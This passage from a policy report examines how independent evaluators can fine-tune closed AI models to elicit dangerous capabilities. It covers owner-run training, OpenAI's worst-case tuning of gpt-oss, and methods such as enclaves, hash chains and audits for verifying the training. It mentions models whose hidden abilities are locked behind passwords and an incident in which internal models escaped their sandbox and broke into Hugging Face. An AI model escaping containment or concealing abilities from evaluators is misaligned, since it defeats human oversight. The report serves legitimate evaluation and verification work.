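Charnock and colleagues sort outside access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads answers, sometimes from a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds gradients, full activations and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function. A job form that accepts an outside dataset but not a custom loss function therefore counts as grey-box access.

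In January 2026 they judged grey-box access to be the state of the art and "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. As a precedent for fine-tuning a closed model, they cite OpenAI, which provided supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets in 2023, but they don't tie this to a particular evaluation of dangerous capabilities. They also report that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had little time, about a week each.

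The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when a model's users can fine-tune it. This ties evaluators' access to what the company sells, and OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning service to many customers. A better reason to give evaluators this access is that a thief could fine-tune stolen weights whether or not the company sells fine-tuning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, goes further and treats fine-tuning access as a minimum. It also proposes that if a company's own evaluators used some form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the company can show they don't need it.

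### How risky is it to let outsiders change a model?

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the security risks of each kind of access to a closed model. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support, and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and "medium" means it meaningfully helps. The paper classes fine-tuning as "write" access, which changes the model's internals.

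| Risk | Read access | Write access | Example for write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Medium | Copying the weights with their safety training removed |
| Working out how to build a similar model | Medium | Not applicable | None |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | High | Planting a backdoor |
| Bypassing safety controls | Medium | High | Removing a safety feature |
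| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | High | Triggering a backdoor |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | An experiment with unforeseen effects |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | An intruder gaining wider privileges |
| Access that outlasts the agreement | Not applicable | High | Continued unauthorised changes |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access is the riskiest kind overall, though they call the ratings indicative. Much of that risk depends on what happens to the altered model. They define manipulation as a lasting change that affects everyone who later uses the model, but an evaluator's tuned copy need not have other users. Removing safety features is often the point of a capability evaluation. The remaining danger is that someone takes the altered copy or keeps access to it. They rate the theft risk of write access below that of read access, which supports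 designs that let an evaluator change weights without seeing them. The controls they list include enclaves, isolated fine-tuning and logins that expire automatically.

Owner-run training avoids most of these risks because no outsider gets write access. That is a large part of its appeal to owners.

### What the European Union's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet that duty. Companies may instead show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission would begin enforcement.

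Companies that sign the Code commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of missing an ability or being deceived by the model. The Code names fine-tuning as one technique. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, so evaluators assessing the risk from stolen weights should assume that the thief can fine-tune the model.

Outside evaluators are to receive adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its activations, its gradients and the version with the fewest safety measures. They should also get enough time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases), enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to fix faults that make the model look weaker than it is.

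The Code is ambiguous about whether the company may do the fine-tuning itself. Its list of kinds of access doesn't include fine-tuning, so a company could argue that it meets the elicitation duty by fine-tuning the model and letting outsiders test the result. An evaluator could reply that outside evaluations have to meet the same elicitation standard, and that the Code defines its lists as minimum examples.

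The Code is clearer about the evaluator's secrets, and bars a company from storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's test runs without express permission. To run the training, the owner must store the training examples, at least for a while, and it is debatable whether these count as inputs to a "test run". The evaluator should therefore give written permission that covers only the agreed training and ends when the training does.

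### How OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss

The best-documented case of an owner running the training for a capability evaluation is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model's weights in 2025, OpenAI trained its own dangerous versions and measured their capabilities. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so testing only the release version would have missed what a determined misuser could make of it.

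*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversary that OpenAI imitated. This adversary had technical skill, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own most effective reinforcement-learning methods to see whether the resulting model would reach "High" capability under its safety framework. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

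The first step was to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it several sets of specialist data:

- public biology and chemistry questions, including WMDP
- internal sets on chemistry and on practical laboratory knowledge
- laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find
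- the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product

The tuned model improved on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the tuned model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. But the tuned model fell short of experts at debugging protocols, despite the extra data aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High".

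For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions. Scores on those puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing the best of several attempts added no more than four percentage points.

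Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. They also acknowledge that OpenAI might have missed some of the model's ability, because its training sets were fairly small, its agent software was simple, and it didn't restore the dangerous biology texts it had filtered out before the original training. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither tuned version reached "High", and the company released the model.

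SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested a tuned version of gpt-oss with several sets of questions and found it generally stronger than the open model DeepSeek R1. The owner, OpenAI, did the training and an outside organisation took part in the testing, which is a useful division of labour. However, the gpt-oss papers describe no arrangement to hide SecureBio's questions from OpenAI, and OpenAI ran another set of virology questions that SecureBio had written.

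### What METR could review

OpenAI also asked outside experts to review its training method. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The transcripts came from o4-mini, an earlier model on which OpenAI had tried the method, because the review took place before the gpt-oss experiments. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

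OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned elicitation or further tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. One was to train on data more like ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten experts, so it mattered a great deal in deciding whether a model would count as "High". OpenAI added the protocols with planted errors to the training data. METR also asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version because the earlier version had overstated performance.

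METR writes that the model card lists 9 of its 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. According to the card, OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang combined, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

The urgent request that METR considers only partly met was for clear criteria for the "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. This matters for owner-run training because an outsider can't judge whether a score is safely low without knowing what score would count as dangerous.

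METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, saying drafts are confidential. METR made the edit and states that its conclusions did not change. But readers lost some evidence of how the criteria had changed between drafts, the subject of METR's main remaining concern.

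OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company chose a review over independent training. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to train for the worst case, so outsiders repeating the training would probably have learned little about it. This argument is reasonable for a seven-figure programme of reinforcement learning with web browsing, but weaker for smaller experiments. An owner could remove much of the barrier by offering evaluators remote training commands like Tinker's.

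The review improved the method, but it gave METR no independent evidence that OpenAI had carried out the training as described. METR also contributed advice rather than secret training data, so the case doesn't show how an owner would treat an evaluator's demonstrations.

### The case for letting the owner do it

The owner's staff know how to train the model. When reviewers asked OpenAI to verify its fine-tuning performance, its team consulted internal researchers about the best settings and adjusted its own where necessary. An outsider would have to find those settings by trial and error, and each poor choice could make the model look less capable than it is. The owner also has software that can train a reasoning model on new tasks while largely preserving its ability to reason.

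Owner-run training can begin immediately because it needs no new training enclave, no review of the evaluator's code and no transfer of weights. If an evaluator has only 20 business days, it may learn more from a good training run by the owner than from spending most of that time setting up a sealed system. The owner can also start from a version of the model without safety training, which it may refuse to place anywhere else.

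### The owner sees the evaluator's data

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to write demonstrations that it is willing to share with the owner and never use them as test questions. The owner trains the model on these demonstrations on its own machines, then loads the tuned weights into an enclave, where the model answers the evaluator's 500 secret questions. Both parts have precedents, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss itself and the Gemini pilot ran a secret test on a closed model. Combining them is still a proposal, but it would need much less new engineering than sealed training.

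The evaluator may not need much disposable data, since the experiments on hidden abilities often needed only a few demonstrations. But the owner can still guess the subject of the test from the data if, for example, all 2,000 demonstrations concern one technique. The evaluator could instead send 200 demonstrations in each of ten subjects and test only one of them. The owner would then have a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, but only 200 demonstrations would bear directly on the test. Harmless demonstrations from a related subject would reveal even less, but they can fail to unlock the ability, as they did with Oak.

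Some data can't be made disposable. A government may be unable to show classified material to a company, and a new demonstration of how to make a weapon is dangerous even if few people at the company read it. These cases require sealed training. The owner may already hold comparable material, as OpenAI did for its biology tests, but the evaluator should check before assuming that disclosure is harmless.

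### The owner may not try hard enough

A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on dangerous abilities. It could lower the score without lying outright by stopping training early, choosing a poor learning rate or assigning the work to a junior team. Even an honest team might lose interest once the score is comfortably below the threshold.

The parties can agree on an *effort budget* before the training starts. It should fix the number of runs, the range of settings, the computing time, the skilled staff time and the rule for choosing the final version. For example, the 36 supervised runs described earlier would take about 360 processor-hours. Trying three learning rates for each would raise that to 1,080 hours. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the whole set would cost $2,700.

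At the same price, a million dollars buys 400,000 processor-hours, about 370 times as much. The budget should therefore depend on the threat. A few thousand dollars may be a fair estimate of what a customer misusing a fine-tuning service would spend, but a criminal group or state with stolen weights could spend far more. Computing time is only part of the effort, so the owner should also use the strongest elicitation methods that its own staff have used on the same model, as Apollo Research's parity rule suggests.

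An effort budget is a promise by the owner, so the evaluator needs evidence that the owner kept it. Getting that evidence is a separate technical problem. Sealed training would help, but it wouldn't guarantee a good effort. The owner could still propose a mediocre program or too narrow a range of settings, and an evaluator that doesn't know the model might approve either.

### The owner may prepare for the test

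Once the owner has the demonstrations, it could train the model before the test to perform badly on similar tasks or refuse them. It could also keep the demonstrations and use them on its next model. Such training might suppress the ability only where the evaluator is likely to look, leaving related dangers in place.

The evaluator can prevent some of this by requiring the owner to commit to an exact version of the model before receiving any data. The enclave can then check that version against the one the owner later releases. The evaluator should also discard its training data after one use and write new examples for the next model. If it can't do this for every model, it should save its best data for the models that worry it most.

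Contracts can prohibit the owner from retaining the evaluator's data, and OpenAI reports that it has given outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". The contract clauses it has published mostly protect OpenAI's own information, including the outputs of unreleased models. An agreement for owner-run training would need to protect the evaluator's demonstrations just as strongly, specify which staff may read them, and set a date for deleting them. Staff who had read the demonstrations could still remember them after that date.

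### Filters may reject the data

A fine-tuning service may screen customers' data for dangerous content, and an evaluator's biology or cybersecurity demonstrations are what such a filter should catch. If the filter rejects the whole job, the evaluator will know. It's worse if the filter silently drops the 600 most relevant of 2,000 demonstrations, because the evaluator might then mistake a low score for a limit of the model's ability.

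Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning because filters on the training data can hide an ability. The owner would need to exempt the evaluation from its filters in writing and report how many examples the training program used, which takes only 11 bits. The exemption must also cover filters on the tuned model's answers, since these can hide an ability too. The gpt-oss experiments show that a company can do dangerous training internally when it wants to, so commercial filters are not a good reason to refuse.

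Filters also threaten confidentiality, because a flagged example may go to a moderator or into a permanent log, which would expose it to people outside the named group. Sealed training could keep the check inside the enclave, but the parties would still have to agree on what the filter may reject.

### Could the evaluator work at the owner's offices?

An outside engineer at the owner's offices could help choose the training settings and watch for a weak effort by the owner. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement an embedded assessment. Independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Those systems could include training environments.

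METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. Fine-tuning a model was not the aim of either assessment, but both show that owners will give outsiders access to sensitive systems.

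For fine-tuning, an embedded evaluator could start the runs, read the logs and ask for another attempt when a result looks suspicious. This addresses weak effort by the owner much better than a document review does, and it lets the evaluator use the owner's expertise and software. It doesn't hide the evaluator's data from the owner, because the owner's administrators still control the machines.

Giving evaluators this access also exposes more of the owner's secrets, some by accident. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest supervising the evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away and imposing a waiting period before they join a competitor. Close supervision would let the owner see the evaluator's methods, so an evaluator who wants to keep them secret may prefer an enclave.

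They also propose better publication terms than METR had for gpt-oss. The company would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any removal affected their conclusions. The same terms would benefit owner-run training even if no evaluator visits the company.

### When is owner-run training enough?

The answer depends partly on the score. A high score on secret questions inside an enclave is good evidence of capability whoever trained the model, because the owner can't fake correct answers to questions it hasn't seen. Believing a low score requires much more trust in the owner.

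| Situation | Is owner-run training enough? | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative company, disposable training data | Usually | Secret tests in an enclave, a fixed model version, an effort budget and evidence that the owner kept to it |
| Cooperative company, training data too dangerous to share | No | Sealed training, or harmless substitute data if they work |
| Company with a strong interest in a low score | For a high score, but not for a low one | An embedded evaluator or sealed training |
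| Rival state | For a high score at most | Sealed training on hardware that both sides trust |

A company counts as cooperative here if it accepts these conditions in advance and has something to lose by breaking them, for example because of a regulator, a contract or the risk of public embarrassment. Good relations between the two teams are not enough, because the people who run the training may not be the ones who decide on the release.

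Those incentives mostly disappear when the owner is a rival state. The evaluator usually can't sue, inspect the staff's work or punish a broken promise. Sending demonstrations would also give the other government dangerous knowledge and reveal what the evaluator's experts know. The two rivals could limit this damage by training only on public material and keeping only the test secret, but the owner could still put little effort into the training. A reassuring score from a model the rival trained itself would therefore be very weak evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

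## How can the evaluator check that the training was done as agreed?

A low score after fine-tuning may mean that the model lacks the ability. The score would also be low if the owner had trained a weaker model, dropped the best examples or never trained at all, and a review of documents, like METR's for gpt-oss, can't rule these out. An evaluator that can't see the weights needs evidence for four claims:

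1. The training started from the right base weights.
2. It used all of the evaluator's data and nothing else.
3. It followed the agreed procedure.
4. The model that answered the test questions is the one the training produced.

### What attestation covers

An attestation identifies the software that the enclave loaded at launch. This is good evidence for the third claim if the hardware is sound and the enclave can run only the approved program. The evaluator also has to be able to rebuild the program from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise, as Trask and colleagues point out, the evaluator learns that the enclave is running some fixed software but not which software.

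The other claims concern data that enters after launch, which the attestation doesn't cover. Even the third claim depends partly on such data, because an approved program given a learning rate of zero would run without errors and leave the weights unchanged. Nobody can state the right hash for the tuned weights in advance, because training changes the weights at every step. Training therefore can't use the check that Trask and colleagues speculate about, in which an enclave could halt a model that tried to alter its own weights because the hash would stop matching.

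The approved program can fill this gap by hashing what it receives and produces. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find another file with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar use of hashes for testing, in which an enclave runs a benchmark and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and test data to the result. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU).

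Schnabl and colleagues' design also has a preparation step, in which the enclave certifies that a compressed model came from a particular original. They mention fine-tuning as another possible preparation step but did not build it. The enclave's statement about fine-tuning would take the same form, linking the hash of the tuned weights to the hashes of the base weights, the data and the program.

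### The chain of hashes for the running example

Training runs crash and restart from checkpoints, so the program should write a record at every step. One statement at the end would be enough if the whole run took place in one enclave without interruption. Liu and Sharma (2026) built a log of this kind in *Training Witnesses*. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so altering or removing a record breaks the link to the next. Each record also has its own signing key, which the program discards after use, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite earlier records.

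For the running example, with H standing for the hash, an adapted version of the chain would be:

- **Record 0:** run number, a fresh random number, H(base weights), H(starting adapter), H(2,000 demonstrations), H(training program and settings)
- **Record t, for steps 1 to 100:** H(record t − 1), H(batch t), H(adapter after step t), H(optimiser state after step t)
- **Record 101:** H(record 100), H(base weights), H(adapter loaded for testing), H(500 questions), H(test program), score

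The enclave creates the first signing key when it starts and includes the matching public key in its attestation, which ties the records to the approved software. The four claims then become comparisons:

| Claim | What attestation alone shows | What the chain adds |
|---|---|---|
| Right base weights | Nothing | Record 0 matches a hash the owner published before receiving any data, and record 101 repeats it |
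| All the data and nothing else | Nothing | The evaluator's own hash of its data matches record 0, and the 100 batches contain each demonstration exactly once |
| Agreed procedure | Which program the enclave loaded | The settings match, and no step is missing |
| Tested model is the trained one | Nothing | The adapter's hash in record 101 matches the one in record 100 |

Comparing hashes of the base weights at the start and end of training would not reveal a brief swap in between, such as the tampering attack that needs only one step. The approved program therefore has to keep the base weights read-only throughout. For testing, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes an enclave that hashes the base model and adapter once at startup and ties every later output to that hash, which avoids rehashing 140 GB for each question.

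With an adapter, the program has to hash about 1.2 GB per step, or 120 GB over the run. Full fine-tuning would raise this to 980 GB per step. Liu and Sharma reduce the work by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashing the smaller product. A change to only a few weights would almost certainly alter the product, and a change spread over many weights is easier to catch by re-running the step.

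The chain could leak information, because a malicious program could write secrets where the hashes should be. The chain's 100 step records contain 300 new hashes of 256 bits each, or 76,800 bits, far more than the 1,000-bit allowance in the earlier example. The step records should therefore stay in the enclave, where a checking program approved by both parties can compare them and release four yes-or-no answers. Any hashes that leave the enclave should be computed with a secret random number, because otherwise anyone who can guess a file's contents can hash the guess and compare.

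A matching base hash shows that the owner used the file it committed to, but that file may not be the model the public uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the code and weights in the evaluation enclave match those in deployment or training. That check would fail even for an honest owner if the evaluator tested a version without safety training, because that version has a different hash. The owner would then need a second chain of evidence linking the tested version to the released one.

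### Training entirely inside an enclave

In sealed training, the chain and the attestation cover every step, so nobody has to repeat any of the work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained two in-house models on eight GPUs with the hardware protections switched on. One had 41 billion parameters, and the other, a *mixture of experts* that uses only part of its network for each token, had about 43 billion. The protections added 10% to 13% to the training time. The study measured only speed. It did not test the security or keep a chain of hashes. *Training Witnesses* has the chain, but its fast version protects the signing keys with a deliberately obscured program instead of an enclave. Combining the chain with hardware-protected training is still a proposal.

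If a job spans several machines, the enclaves must also check one another. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording where models come from, listed this as future work.

These checks depend on the hardware being secure. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign a false attestation and a matching false chain. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. Evaluators may therefore want a check that doesn't depend on the machine that did the training, and they need one if the owner trains on ordinary machines.

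### Re-running part of the work

The owner can save its state at intervals, and a checker can start from one saved state, repeat the training and see whether it arrives at the next. This takes as much computing as the original segment, so the checker repeats only a sample. If the owner faked a fraction f of the segments and the checker picks m of them at random, the chance of missing every fake is about

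(1 − f)ᵐ

To have a 95% chance of catching an owner who skipped 5% of the segments, the checker must re-run m segments, where 0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05. Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, it has to re-run 59. It would need only 11 to catch an owner who skipped 25%, and 299 to catch one who skipped 1%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the training. The 36 runs in the earlier example have 3,600 steps in total, and 58 checks are enough because the checker never picks the same step twice. A single run has only 100 steps. If the owner skipped five of them, the checker would have to repeat 45 steps.

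Liu and Sharma re-run 1% of steps, which suits the long training runs they designed their method for. In tests on models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, the method slowed training by at most 19% and detected harmful amounts of altered data almost every time. In a run of 100 steps, however, a 1% rate would check one step on average, and an owner who faked five steps would escape detection 95% of the time. Faking a single step could also be enough to spoil the training. Since one pass over the evaluator's data takes only about three minutes, the parties may as well re-run the whole pass if they have a second trusted machine.

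The steps to re-run must be chosen at random, and the owner must not learn which they are before committing to its records. In *Training Witnesses*, the hash of each finished record, mixed with a secret, decides whether the program re-runs that step. Each run gets only one attempt, and stopping early counts as failure. Otherwise a trainer could repeat the run until the checks happened to miss the cheating.

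### Numerical differences and proof-of-learning

Two training runs can end with slightly different weights even when both were done as agreed, because GPUs add up long lists of numbers in varying orders and round as they go. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and someone who cheats can try to keep the effect on the weights small enough to be accepted.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) shows why the size of this tolerance matters. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights, and the verifier repeats the largest updates, on the reasoning that a forged log probably contains a sudden jump somewhere. The verifier accepts the log if the results are close enough. But because the rule is fixed, a forger knows which updates to get right. One suggested tolerance was the average size of a few updates, which could be wide enough to hide a skipped step.

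*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes attacks guaranteed to produce a false log that passes the original check. It also notes that the original scheme had no formal security analysis. Liu and Sharma add that saving so many intermediate weights is impractical for large models. An evaluator shouldn't rely on the original scheme, but re-running is still useful if the selection is random and the tolerance is tight. The checker can tighten the tolerance by using the same type of hardware and the same compiled program as the trainer.

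### An audit method for proprietary models

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed to let a customer check the fine-tuning that a closed model's owner runs on its behalf. The customer supplies the data and settings but never sees the weights. The owner trains on its usual machines and can see the data.

AFTUNE divides the training into a grid of blocks, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. A block might cover four layers for eight steps. The owner saves the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the parameters and optimiser state between one group of steps and the next. The owner sends hashes of all these to the customer and keeps the data itself. To save storage, the owner can keep only some of the parameter checkpoints and recompute the rest when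 needed.

After training, the customer chooses which blocks to audit. An enclave on the owner's premises loads a block, checks the saved data against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The owner computed those hashes, so auditing one block proves little by itself. But each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, and the links lead back to the hash of the base model, which was published in advance, and the customer's own data, neither of which the owner can alter.

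Jin and colleagues tested the method on open models, using 2,048 training examples. The ranges in the table come from using different block sizes for full fine-tuning and different checkpoint intervals for adapters.

| Model and training method | Extra training time | Saved audit data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, full fine-tuning | 11% to 28% | 179 to 304 GB | 30 to 122 seconds |
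| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 18% to 36% | 131 to 201 GB | 21 to 76 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B, adapter | 13% to 14% | 151 to 152 GB | 41 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 16% to 17% | 115 to 118 GB | 34 seconds |

The detection rates below are calculated for Llama 3.1 8B, with the run divided into 128 blocks of four layers and eight steps each.

| What the owner does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
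|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 20%, chosen from the whole grid | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training data | 10%, chosen from blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Replaces the whole model at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Changes 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

The high detection rate for replaced data is consistent with checking about 13 of the 16 blocks that take in data, which is 10% of all 128 blocks in the grid. An evaluator that checked only 10% of those 16 blocks would detect replaced data much less often.

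AFTUNE is good at catching an owner that saves money by doing less training, but weak at catching small, targeted changes, so an evaluator worried about sabotage should check every block. For full fine-tuning, checking all 128 blocks at 48 seconds each would take about 1.7 hours on one enclave, plus the time to prepare the blocks. The work could be split across several enclaves.

Jin and colleagues also tried to hide attacks within the numerical tolerance. In training, the smallest harmful changes to the weights were far larger than the rounding errors, even in the commonly used 16-bit format. In inference, rounding errors in the same format were large enough to hide a change to an answer. Using a 32-bit format prevented this. An evaluator that uses AFTUNE to check the test answers should therefore require 32-bit inference, even if the training used 16 bits.

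The enclaves had 16 GB of memory. Four layers of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 7 GB, so adapter training at that size might fit, but the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The saved activations and gradients are also joint secrets. When the owner runs the training, saving them reveals little more, because the owner can already read the demonstrations, but the owner then has more than 100 GB of additional data to delete afterwards.

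Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to train large models entirely inside enclaves. Asad and Grunseid trained models about three times as large with similar or lower overhead, which weakens that argument. Sealed training is the better choice where the hardware is available, because it checks every step and hides the data. AFTUNE suits an owner without such hardware, and its enclaves don't require the evaluator to trust the GPU maker.

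### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The proof relies on mathematics, so it would remain valid even if someone broke the enclave. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries state from step to step, often involves randomness and requires far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes adapters as the natural place to start because the large base model stays fixed.

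*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of adapter training on models with up to 13 billion parameters, timed for one training step on a single example. For the slowest model, OPT-13B, generating the proof took 249 seconds, the cryptographic commitments to the values involved took another 554 seconds, and checking the proof took under four seconds.

At that rate, proving a run on 2,000 demonstrations would take about 19 days on one GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the model's size, the proof for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 100 days, while the training run itself takes three minutes on eight GPUs. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. The method also does not hide the evaluator's data from the owner, because whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the demonstrations.

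Proving only the result of training takes less computation than proving the steps. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the owner proves what loss the model achieves on them. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, but that time doesn't cover the complete protocol.

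This proves that the tested weights are the committed ones, but the owner could have trained them badly or not at all. The owner also sees the test texts, and the auditor has to know the model's architecture. Both parties would therefore give up secrets that an enclave could protect.

| Method | Largest model so far | What the evaluator has to trust | Hides the evaluator's data from the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
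| Training in an enclave, Asad and Grunseid | About 43 billion parameters, in speed tests without a hash chain | The processor and GPU makers | Yes |
| Signed log with 1% re-runs, Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | An obscured program on the trainer's machine | Not from the trainer |
| Block audits, Jin and colleagues | 14 billion | The processor maker and the sampling | No |
| Original proof-of-learning | Under 1 billion | A numerical tolerance that attackers can exploit | No |
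| Proof of adapter training, Liao and colleagues | 13 billion, for one step on one example | The cryptography | No |
| Proof of the result, Liang and colleagues | 13 billion, main operations only | The cryptography | No |

### Did the training bring out what the model can do?

An owner can follow every instruction and still get a poor result if the learning rate was wrong for the model or the agreed run was too short. None of the methods above would detect this problem.

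The simplest quality check is the training curve, which plots the loss at each step. A flat curve suggests that the updates were too small, and sudden spikes suggest that they were too large. If the loss falls on the training data but rises on examples kept out of training, the model is memorising. The evaluator doesn't need exact figures. Ten points on the curve, each rounded to one of eight levels, would release only 30 bits. But a healthy curve shows only that the model learned its training data, which may not bring out the skills being evaluated. For example, training Oak on other tasks did not unlock its security skills.

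The evaluator can also teach the model something harmless that it couldn't already know, such as the meanings of ten invented words, and ask about them afterwards. Jin and colleagues describe vTune, a related method that plants a hidden response in the training data. They point out that it catches only an owner who skips the training completely. To check for filtering as well, the evaluator can put some of the invented words in its most sensitive demonstrations. If the model learns every word except those, a filter has probably removed those demonstrations.

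This works best in sealed training, because an owner who can read the data could train on the invented words and neglect the rest. Learning ten words is also much easier than recovering a suppressed ability, so success shows that the training pipeline works but not that it is strong enough to recover one.

A control model tests the strength of the pipeline. The evaluator takes a public model of similar size, hides a known ability behind a password, and sends it through the same program with the same amount of data and effort. The result is the share of the hidden ability that training recovers:

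recovery = (score after training − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the control scores 30% when locked, 70% with the password and 62% after training, the training has recovered 32 of the 40 percentage points lost to locking, or 80%. The parties should agree on a minimum recovery before they start. If the control's recovery is below that minimum, a low score from the owner's model is inconclusive, and the evaluator should change the settings and try again.

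Even a successful control doesn't guarantee that the fine-tuning will work on the real model. A password lock may be easier to undo than whatever suppresses the ability in the real model, and the best learning rate for a public model may not suit the owner's. Using several kinds of lock would help with the first problem, especially if one includes the circuit-breaking that fine-tuning mostly failed to undo. To address the second, the owner could let the program lock a copy of the owner's model inside the enclave, though this would require another training run.

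The evaluator should release its secret questions only once the tuned weights are fixed. Liang and colleagues use this order so that a trainer can't adapt the model to the test. In the running example, the evaluator would put the encrypted questions and their hash into the enclave before training, and the program would decrypt them only after writing record 100. Submitting the questions in advance also stops the evaluator from replacing them with easier or harder ones after seeing how the training went. The enclave should also number every run before it starts and report any that stop early, so that the owner can't discard the run in which its model did best.

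## How are the fine-tuned weights destroyed, and who can confirm it?

Once the program has graded the model's answers, the tuned weights are a liability to both the owner and the evaluator. If the training worked, they are more dangerous than the base weights. For example, OpenAI's tuned version of gpt-oss refused almost nothing. The tuned weights may also contain passages from the evaluator's demonstrations, since an adapter is easily large enough to store them.

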